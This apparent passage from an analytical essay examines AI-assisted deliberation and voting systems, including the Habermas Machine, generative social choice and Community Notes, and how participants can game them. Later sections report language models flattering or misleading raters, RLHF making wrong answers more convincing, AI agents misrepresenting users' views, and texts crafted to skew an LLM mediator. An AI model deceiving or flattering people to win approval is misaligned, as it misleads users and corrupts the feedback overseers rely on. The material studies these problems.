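6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The program uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The model in step 3 learned from earlier participants' rankings, using the same S-shaped formula as standard chatbot training, but it makes a separate prediction for each person, so it doesn't merge people who disagree into one set of scores. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the popularity of its statements.

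### The Schulze method and an exaggerated opinion

The Schulze method compares every pair of statements. Let $N(X,Y)$ be the number of people who rank $X$ above $Y$. If that is a majority, there is a link from $X$ to $Y$ with strength $N(X,Y)$. A path is a chain of links, and it is only as strong as its weakest link:

$$p(X,Y) = \max_{\text{paths from } X \text{ to } Y} \;\; \min_{\text{links in the path}} N.$$

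A statement $X$ defeats $Y$ if $p(X,Y) > p(Y,X)$, and the winner is a statement that no other statement defeats. A statement that beats all the others head to head always wins, and the method breaks majority cycles at their weakest link. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which matters when a language model has written 16 similar texts.

Suppose five residents are discussing cars on their lane. Statement A would ban cars, B would allow them at certain hours, and C would change nothing.

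| Resident | True ranking | Ranking predicted from her or his opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| Ben | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Carla | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Dev | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Ella | C, B, A | C, B, A |

With the true rankings, B beats both A and C by 3 to 2 and wins. But Ana exaggerated by writing that limited hours would be worse than leaving the lane alone, so the model predicts that she would rank B last. C now beats B by 3 to 2, B still beats A by 3 to 2, and A beats C by 4 to 1. The path from A to B through C has a strength of 3, the same as the direct link from B to A, so A and B tie. If a coin toss settles the tie and Ana values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, exaggerating raises her expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8.

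The residents would still rank the remaining statements themselves, which limits the damage, but they can't vote for a statement the program has already discarded.

Ana's opinion also influences the candidate statements that the program writes. To study this, Tessler and colleagues placed opinions and statements on a line from disagreement to agreement. On average, 29 percent of a group held the minority view, and the position of the initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. The program therefore behaved much like an average, which rewards exaggeration, as Carla's reported maintenance fee showed earlier. Tessler and colleagues point out that combining rankings gives less influence to people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. This protects the simulated election but not the writing of the candidate statements.

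The same 2026 paper acknowledges that the system assumes people give their sincere opinions. If they don't, the statements may misrepresent what the group agrees on. The researchers say the system's complexity makes the effects of strategic behavior hard to predict, and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, citing experiments by Holliday and colleagues on voting networks. They call for attempts to break the system, ways to detect insincere opinions, and aggregation rules that account for strategic behavior.

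Participants can also target the language model directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested texts designed to amplify one viewpoint, erase another or change the subject. It found that combining detection, structured summaries of opinions and further training greatly reduced the amplification of one viewpoint.

The incentives become stronger when the same participants write the statements and vote on them. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) run a public platform where AI agents do both for their users and the Schulze method chooses the winner. They worry that an agent trying to write a winning statement could misrepresent its user's beliefs. Agents can also misrepresent users without acting strategically. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745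 against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

### How people responded to the statements

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They recruited 439 people in 75 groups to compare the system with human mediators. One member of each group wrote statements for the others and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

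The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this experiment didn't include critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but their advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's judgments of whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view didn't differ significantly between the machine and the mediators.

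Participants in three further groups chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred the revision only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the program used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others, which is good evidence that the critiques helped.

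The discussions also brought people's positions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

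In an exploratory analysis, views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may not require an AI mediator. The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 percent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 percent. The revised statements still gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, more than their share of the group.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose again, and there was some evidence that groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. These discussions did not decide any policy, so participants had little to gain by misrepresenting their views. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political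 stakes were real.

### Whether deliberation should aim at consensus

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is compatible with people's autonomy. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation structured toward consensus. On this reading, the right kind of discussion is possible only once some consensus exists, and people who design a system to search for the most acceptable text misunderstand the purpose of discussion.

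*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises the related objection that the experiments don't show why participants gave high ratings. Participants may have considered opposing views and reasoned their way to common ground, or the program may have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

In reply, Tessler and colleagues distinguish common ground from shared belief. Their 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation. It can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. People may also endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process. The researchers see the statements as proposals for people to criticize, amend or reject, not as binding decisions.

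This answers part of the objection, since a group can agree on a text that describes its disagreement. But the system's training rewards endorsement, with no extra reward for stating a disagreement clearly. The 2026 paper warns that maximizing endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. People also changed their positions in these experiments, which suggests that more than wording was involved but doesn't prove that they reasoned well. The next section covers the separate problem of people approving a text because it has persuaded or flattered them.

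### Generative social choice

A designer can avoid forcing a consensus by choosing several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that produces a *slate* of $k$ statements for $n$ people, each representing an equal share of them. The statements may contradict one another.

The method asks a language model two kinds of question. One is how highly a given person would rate a given statement. The other is which statement, out of all possible texts, would get the highest rating from the $r$-th most favorable person in a group. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure is:

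1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and match it to the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with the rest until the slate has five statements.

If the language model answers both kinds of question perfectly, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. Let $\omega(i)$ be the statement matched to person $i$. The condition is that no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ satisfy

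$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement, there is no text that every member rates at or above some level while every member rates their assigned statement below that level.

To see why, suppose 20 people all rate $\alpha$ at 5 or higher but rate the statements they are matched to below 5. Just before the procedure first sets one of them aside, all 20 are still available, so $\alpha$ is a possible choice with a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The procedure must therefore choose a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high. Everyone it matches to that statement rates it 5 or higher, including the one of the 20 being set aside, which contradicts the assumption.

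The guarantee covers only groups whose members all cross the same threshold. If one person's rating would rise from 1 to 2 and another's from 4 to 5, they cross no common threshold. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger condition, covering every group whose members all gain, is sometimes impossible to satisfy.

### Testing the slate on opinions about abortion

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to summarize the views of 100 US residents on abortion. The model was good at writing a statement for a given group but poor at choosing the groups, so the researchers had it score each person on 50 features and used a clustering program to form them. The model also predicted how people would rate statements, without having seen those ratings, and was off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

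Three of the five resulting statements clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| Result | Generative social choice | GPT-4o asked directly for five statements |
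|---|---|---|
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating of own statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group preferring a statement from the other slate, by the test above | 5 | 9 |

A group of 20 would have violated the guarantee, but testing each slate against the other's statements found no group that large. The advantage over simply asking GPT-4o was small. The high ratings are also partly due to the matching, which gave people statements they already liked as far as the equal group sizes allowed. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74.

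Real language models make mistakes, which can invalidate the original guarantee. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved a version that weakens gradually as the errors grow. Under this version, a group can be left out only if it falls below a somewhat higher size requirement or its members would gain only a little. The paper also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a larger group gets more of the available words. Its system did better than four alternatives on drug reviews and on proposals for improving a city.

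### Hiding support for a popular statement

Both guarantees assume that people answer truthfully, but people can sometimes get a better result by hiding their support. Suppose four residents need a slate of two and would rate the candidate statements as follows.

| Resident | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Each statement represents two people, so the procedure ranks statements by their second-highest rating. If everyone is honest, it chooses P first and matches it to Ana and Ben, then chooses Q for Carla and Dev. But Ana's favorite is R. If her answers suggest that she would rate P at 0, P's second-highest rating drops to 3, and R comes first with 4. The procedure then matches R to Ana and Carla and chooses P for Ben and Dev. Ana gets her favorite statement, and P is still on the slate because others support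 it. Dev is now matched to a statement he rates 3 instead of one he rates 5.

Fish and colleagues say the system needs protection against malicious inputs before anyone uses it for important decisions. They suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and adopting the slate only if those votes reveal no violation. The vote would catch a language model's errors, but Ana could repeat her false rating in it.

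### Community Notes

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that lets users add context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

The company's researchers published the basic scoring model in 2022. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

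$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general average, $i_u$ is how generous the user tends to be, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a spectrum of opinion. The program doesn't ask about anyone's politics. It learns all these numbers from the ratings by minimizing

$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i \Big(\mu^2 + \sum_u i_u^2 + \sum_n i_n^2\Big) + \lambda_f \Big(\sum_u f_u^2 + \sum_n f_n^2\Big).$$

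The penalty $\lambda_i$ is five times $\lambda_f$, so the program attributes a high rating to shared viewpoint where possible. In the basic model, a note needs at least five ratings and an $i_n$ of about 0.40 or more to appear. X has since added more models and checks.

To see the effect in a simplified case, suppose there are two camps of raters, one with $f_u = 1$ and the other with $f_u = -1$. Suppose also that $\mu + i_u = 0.3$ for everyone and that the penalties are negligible. 90 raters from the first camp and 10 from the second rated the first note below.

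| Note | Average in first camp | Average in second camp | Overall average | $i_n$ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |

The first note has the higher overall average, but in the model, viewpoint accounts for much of its support. More supporters from the first camp would not help it.

### Coordinated ratings, coverage and AI-written notes

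This design defeats a simple campaign by one side, but it gives extra influence to anyone who can affect the smaller camp's average. Suppose 20 people from each camp have rated the second note. Seven more people from the second camp could hide it by rating it unhelpful, because this would lower $i_n$ to just under 0.40. If only five people from that camp had rated it, two more would be enough.

Getting a one-sided note shown takes more preparation. Seven supporters of the first note could do it if they had previously rated other notes the way the second camp does, so that the program counted them as part of that camp. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025) simulated the Community Notes algorithm and found that a minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The simulated algorithm also withheld many helpful notes when nobody was attacking it.

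X gives contributors another reason to misreport, because they earn the right to write notes partly by giving ratings that match a note's eventual status. A contributor who thinks a note is good but expects it to fail may therefore do better to rate it unhelpful. Similarly, paying annotators for agreeing with each other can reward lying.

The high threshold also limits coverage. Soham De and colleagues (2025), in their work on AI-written notes called Supernotes, reported that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is accurate.

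De and colleagues had a language model combine existing notes into many new versions, then used a model trained on past ratings to pick the version most likely to appeal across viewpoints. Participants preferred that version to the best existing note 75 percent of the time. Tessler and colleagues call this promising early evidence for improving notes with a tool similar to the Habermas Machine. In July 2025, X began testing notes submitted by AI programs, with human raters still deciding which ones to show. AI can increase the number of notes much faster than the number of raters grows, and a note with few ratings is easier for a small group to manipulate.

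### What each system counts as endorsement

The three systems can select different statements from the same set of opinions. Suppose 80 people in one camp love statement L and 20 in another reject it, while everyone moderately likes statement M. The Schulze method picks L, because 80 people rank it above M. A slate of five would give the larger camp four statements and the smaller camp one, if each camp's members prefer their own statements to M. The Community Notes model would reject L and could accept M.

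The Habermas Machine's voting rule favors majorities, so the system protects minorities mainly through how it writes and revises statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that the system infers people's support for the candidate statements instead of asking them directly.

| System | What counts as endorsement | Misreport it invites |
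|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A high place in the group's predicted rankings, then in its actual rankings | Exaggerating one's dislike of a compromise |
| Generative social choice | A high predicted rating from each person for the one statement that represents them | Hiding support for a statement that others will secure anyway |
| Community Notes | Ratings of "helpful" beyond what shared viewpoint explains | Rating as a bloc, or building a false rating history to appear to belong to the other camp |

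Even with a final vote between the chosen text and a fixed alternative, people would still have an incentive to misreport their views earlier, when their answers determine which text reaches the ballot.

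## Checking that approval reflects participants' interests

Even when everyone votes honestly, a mechanism can win a vote without serving the people who live under it. It may take from a minority and give to a majority, or voters may misjudge how it will affect them. A system that communicates with voters can also win their approval by changing how they judge it.

### Paying a majority at a minority's expense

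Suppose a program has to divide 30 coins among Ana, Ben and Carla, and the rival mechanism gives each of them 10. They can't all get more than 10, so the program can win at most two votes. Any division that gives two people more than 10 wins two votes, so (11, 11, 8) and (15, 15, 0) score the same under an exact vote count.

The smooth vote count does not. If Ana and Ben each get $10 + d$ coins, Carla gets $10 - 2d$, and the smooth count is

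$$F(d) = 2\,\sigma(sd) + \sigma(-2sd), \qquad F'(d) = 2s\,\big[\sigma'(sd) - \sigma'(2sd)\big].$$

The steepness of the S-shaped curve, $\sigma'$, is greatest at zero and falls in both directions, so the bracket is positive for every $d$ above zero. The count therefore keeps rising until $d = 5$, when Carla has nothing.

| Division | Exact votes | Smooth count at a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1.5 | 1.50 |
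| (11, 11, 8) | 2 | 1.58 |
| (12, 12, 6) | 2 | 1.78 |
| (15, 15, 0) | 2 | 1.99 |

In larger groups, the smooth count can also increase the number of people who lose. If 100 people would each get 10 coins under the rival, a program can win 99 votes by taking 10 coins from one person and sharing them among the rest. But each winner then gains only about 0.1 coins, which adds little more to the smooth count than a tie would. At a slope of 1, the program scores highest by taking everything from 20 people and giving the other 80 an extra 2.5 coins each.

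A minority has some protection when others need its cooperation. In the investment game, a mechanism that neglected the head player lost votes because that player stopped contributing. Carla has no such power because the sum is fixed. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority", though they consider the danger less acute in their game, where the poorer players outnumber the richer one. They mention fairness constraints on the training target as a possible correction but don't endorse them.

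To test for this problem, a designer can report payoffs and votes separately for each role and income level, and check whether the same people lose every time. If a program randomly picks one person to get nothing in each round, Ana, Ben and Carla each average 10 coins in the long run. If it always picks Carla, she averages zero. The mechanism wins two thirds of the votes in both cases.

### Safeguards for minorities

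The table compares four requirements that a new mechanism might have to meet. In its example, 60 people belong to one group and 40 to another, and the rival again gives everyone 10 coins.

| Requirement | Worst division it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all votes | 49 people get nothing, possibly including everyone in the smaller group | Little protection |
| At least two thirds of all votes | 33 people get nothing | Any 34 people can block a change |
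| More than half of all votes, and at least 6 coins for everyone | 49 people get 6 coins | Less room to redistribute |
| More than half of the votes in each group | 48 people get nothing, including at most 19 from the smaller group | 20 people in the smaller group can block a change |

A higher threshold reduces the number of people who can lose, but not how much each can lose. It also protects the existing arrangement, fair or not. If 34 people receive 20 coins each and the other 66 receive less than 5, a two-thirds requirement lets the 34 block a return to equal shares.

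A guaranteed minimum limits each person's loss directly. With a minimum of 6 coins, the program's best division for Ana, Ben and Carla becomes (12, 12, 6). If the minimum is 10, only the equal split remains, so nobody can lose but the mechanism can't redistribute anything. The designer also has to choose a minimum the group can afford. In the investment game, paying players who contribute nothing would weaken the incentive to contribute. If the minimum depends on what people say they need, they have a reason to exaggerate.

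Separate approval stops a majority from singling out a known group, but it does little for a minority scattered across groups. Someone also has to decide which divisions matter, since a vote that protects rich and poor separately may not protect old and young. People may misstate their group if belonging to a small one gives them more influence.

A minimum payoff is usually the best place to start because it limits how much a participant can lose, which a vote count doesn't measure. A designer can also require a group's separate approval when past treatment gives that group reason to fear the majority.

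### Voting against a beneficial rule

People can also vote against their own interests by mistake. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017), students played a two-person game and voted on whether to add a tax. The tax took 1 point from a player who cooperated and 4 from a player who did not.

| Players' choices | Earnings without the tax | Earnings with the tax |
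|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| Only one cooperates | 3 for the cooperator, 11 for the other | 2 for the cooperator, 7 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | 5 each | 1 each |

Without the tax, a player always earns more by not cooperating, so two self-interested players end up with 5 each. With the tax, a player always earns more by cooperating, so they end up with 8 each. The tax lowers every payoff in the table but still leaves both players 3 points better off, because it changes what they do.

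Suppose a voter expects not to cooperate without the tax and to cooperate with it. If $\Delta$ is how much they think the tax will raise the other player's chance of cooperating, their expected gain from the tax is

$$\underbrace{-4}_{\text{tax if nobody changes}} \;+\; \underbrace{1}_{\text{own change}} \;+\; \underbrace{6\Delta}_{\text{other player's change}}.$$

They should support the tax if they expect it to raise cooperation by more than 50 percentage points.

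The main experiment had 768 participants. In the sessions with a vote, students played five rounds of one version of the game, then chose a version for later rounds. A majority, 53.6 percent, voted for the version without the tax. When groups played the version they had chosen, cooperation was 96 percent with the tax and 23 percent without it, and players earned an average of 7.74 points a round compared with 5.90.

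Voters who had started without the tax expected it to raise cooperation by 35 points on average, but the actual increase was about 76. Half of those who started with the tax voted to remove it, so attachment to the familiar rule doesn't explain the result.

Dal Bó and colleagues then tested whether these beliefs caused the votes. Another 192 students would play against a computer that copied earlier participants' choices, and the researchers fixed the students' own moves in advance. Half saw results from earlier groups in which cooperation was 50 percent with or without the tax, and 76 percent voted against it. The other half saw groups in which cooperation was 17 percent without the tax and 83 percent with it, and 42 percent voted against it. This is strong evidence that people opposed the tax because they underestimated how much it would change others' behavior.

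In some sessions, the vote of one randomly chosen group member decided which game the group played, so honest voting was the best strategy. About 53 percent of the students who had started without the tax still made the mistake of voting against it. A program trained on these votes would learn to avoid rules with obvious costs, even when the resulting changes in behavior would outweigh those costs.

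### Avoiding sanctions and then choosing them

Experience can reverse people's first judgment. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment by Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach that appeared in *Science* in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two communities. Members of both could contribute to a shared fund, but only members of one could also reward or punish each other. Taking 3 units from another member cost the punisher 1 unit.

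The share of participants who chose the community with sanctions rose from 37 percent in the first round to 93 percent in the last. By then, members of that community were contributing an average of 19.4 of their 20 units, while members of the other community contributed nothing.

A participant who avoided the community with sanctions at first and joined it later could have been following their own interests throughout. In the first round, members of that community earned an average of 38.1 units, compared with 44.4 in the other community, because they punished so heavily. From the fifth round onward, high contributors who accepted sanctions earned more than people who contributed little in the other community.

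Each participant in this experiment chose which community to join, and in the first round 63 percent chose the one without sanctions. If that round had been a binding majority vote, everyone would have had to join that community, and nobody would have discovered how well sanctions eventually worked. Voluntary trials can therefore reveal the value of a rule that would lose an early vote.

The pattern also holds outside the original laboratory. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. The share choosing sanctions in the last round ranged from 64 percent in Oxford to 97 percent in Zurich. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more in the last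 round.

### When to measure approval

A vote before a trial measures what people expect, and a vote soon after the start also reflects the difficulty of adjusting. A later vote is usually the best guide to life under the rule once people have adjusted, provided the trial is long enough. In a version of Gürerk's experiment that allowed punishment but not rewards, the community with punishment took 15 rounds on average to become more profitable than the one without. A ten-round trial like the one in the investment game might have favored the community that later became less profitable.

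Experience doesn't correct every mistake either. When Dal Bó and colleagues held a new vote before each round, opposition to the tax fell from 51 percent in the first vote to 28 percent in the fifth. Most of the remaining opponents had already played under the tax, and 72 percent of them had seen it raise cooperation by more than the 50 points needed to make it worthwhile.

A designer can check for mistaken approval by letting everyone play under both mechanisms until their behavior settles, then calculating

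$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ votes for } M \text{ and } \bar u_i(M) < \bar u_i(R)\,\big],$$

where $\bar u_i$ is participant $i$'s average earnings in the settled rounds. Some of these people may knowingly accept less money for a rule they consider fairer, so the designer should also ask for their reasons. The participants should vote at least twice, before the trial and after it, and only the later vote should decide which mechanism they keep.

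Showing people earlier results can shorten the trial. When Gürerk gave 72 new participants the average results from the earlier punishment experiment, 54 percent chose the community with punishment in the first round, up from 31 percent. That community became the more profitable one after about 7 rounds instead of 15. A designer can do this only if another group has already tried the mechanism.

Another remedy is to change the rule so that it appeals even to people who expect others not to adjust their behavior. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, call this a *priority policy*. When only one player cooperates, the policy gives that player a prize and penalizes the other.

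In the untaxed game from the table, for example, a prize and penalty of 3 would give a lone cooperator 6 points instead of 3 and the other player 8 instead of 11. Cooperating would then be best whatever the other player did. A pessimistic voter would expect to earn 6 by cooperating alone, which is better than the 5 they get now. Once both players cooperate, neither the prize nor the penalty applies, and each earns 9.

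In an experiment with 1,104 participants, 27.5 percent voted for a corrective tax before trying it. Adding priority incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7 percent, and 70 percent voted for a priority policy without a tax. The main danger of the method is that it works without correcting anyone's beliefs, so designers could win votes for a harmful rule by making promises they will never have to keep. Designers should therefore use it only for a mechanism that other evidence has shown to be good for participants.

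### Flattering and misleading the people who judge

A rule for sharing money affects people mainly through what they earn, but a system that writes to people can also win their approval by flattering or misleading them.

Suppose a language model answers half of its questions correctly. Raters approve 80 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so its overall approval is 60 percent. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65 percent of them, its overall approval rises to 72.5 percent although it is no more accurate.

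In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge models' answers to difficult questions. Training the models on human feedback made their answers more convincing but no more accurate. Raters' approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming tasks.

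In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training target, and that the update as a whole had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, so a simple approval test would not have stopped the release. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, links the episode to training that rewards short-term approval. When raters reward affirmation, a model can go from comforting a distressed user to endorsing the user's false beliefs.

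Work from 2026 suggests that flattery has more than one source. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more *sycophantic* (inclined to flatter and agree). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) extends the question to models that adapt to individual users.

As its title indicates, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that people's preferences are at fault. It measures sycophancy at different points in training with three tests:

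- how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects
- how often it repeats the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology
- how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise, compared with human replies

If preference data are not the main cause, removing unreliable ratings won't be enough to prevent flattery. But the GPT-4o update shows that a company can make flattery worse by giving approval more weight.

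A good test measures approval and results separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this with two tasks, in which people discuss contested opinions or get feedback on their own writing. It records what they think of the model, as well as whether they change their opinions, how confident they become, how they revise their writing and how good the final text is. The study also uses the model's ordinary behavior as a baseline to test whether additional flattery increases approval.

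A designer could run a similar test on a system that writes group statements. After a discussion, people who took no part could read the same opinions and judge the winning statement. If they rate it much lower than the participants do, the system may have persuaded the participants instead of representing them, although the participants may also have learned something from the discussion. The main remedy is to keep the system from persuading people to approve its output. A separate party should describe the options, and designers should train the system partly on a result that flattery can't improve, such as whether readers can answer factual questions correctly afterward.

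### Whether a vote avoids imposing the designer's values

All these safeguards require the designer to make judgments, such as where to set the minimum payoff or which results count. That seems to weaken one of the main arguments for an endorsement objective. Koster and colleagues argue that training on votes spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing an objective for each problem. Designers who instead maximize total earnings or equality impose their own view of what matters.

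The argument is partly right, because votes determined how the trained mechanism balanced productivity against equality. But Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers still have to decide which groups to sample and how to combine their preferences.

Researchers' design decisions can change which mechanism wins. The trained mechanism lost to the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups but won overall, so the result depended partly on how many groups the researchers recruited at each level of inequality. The researchers also chose which mechanisms it competed against, and Koster and colleagues describe this choice as one way for people to keep control of the process.

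Players mostly voted for the referee they expected to benefit them personally, so a ballot asking which referee was fairer might have produced a different winner.

The designer's values still affect a vote, but only through choices that others can inspect and repeat. The designer should run the vote with different electorates, rival mechanisms and questions, and publish the cases in which the winner changes. Tacchetti and colleagues also suggest choosing stakeholders carefully or using machine learning to help select representatives without bias. They still regard training on votes as a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

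### Endorsing a rule that nobody can read

People can reasonably approve of a mechanism they don't understand, as they do with many medicines, but if they judge it by experience, they may miss problems in situations they haven't encountered. Suppose a mechanism divides a fund fairly in 99 percent of rounds and gives everything to one player in the rest. Someone who plays ten rounds has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing an unfair one, and could then vote for the mechanism with no reason to suspect it.

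People who can read a rule may object to it before living under it. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the AI Economist's original tax plan charged marginal rates above 50 percent at every income, with rates of up to 80 percent for lower earners. They doubt that voters would accept this plan, and a voter could reject it after reading only a list of the rates.

Making a mechanism readable can require limiting what it can do. Koster and colleagues left memory out of the investment-game network, which let them plot its policy as a simple surface and kept it from tracking individual players. But without memory, the mechanism could not respond to a player's earlier conduct. The players never saw the plot, so their votes are evidence that they liked the results, not that they endorsed the rule.

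A designer can test whether participants understand a mechanism by describing it and asking them to predict its payouts in unfamiliar cases, including rare ones. If those who predict accurately are much less likely to vote for the mechanism, its support probably depends on misunderstanding. Publishing code and data helps experts find problems, but most participants need a short, accurate description. If none exists, the designer can offer a simpler mechanism and let people decide whether the simplicity is worth the loss in performance.

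Publishing a rule can also make it easier to manipulate, unless it is strategyproof. Carla gains nothing from learning that the maintenance fee is the median of the reports, but if it is the average, she can use the formula to calculate exactly how much to exaggerate. Keeping the formula secret would offer little protection, since people can learn through repeated use which lies benefit them, and secrecy would give an advantage to anyone with inside knowledge.
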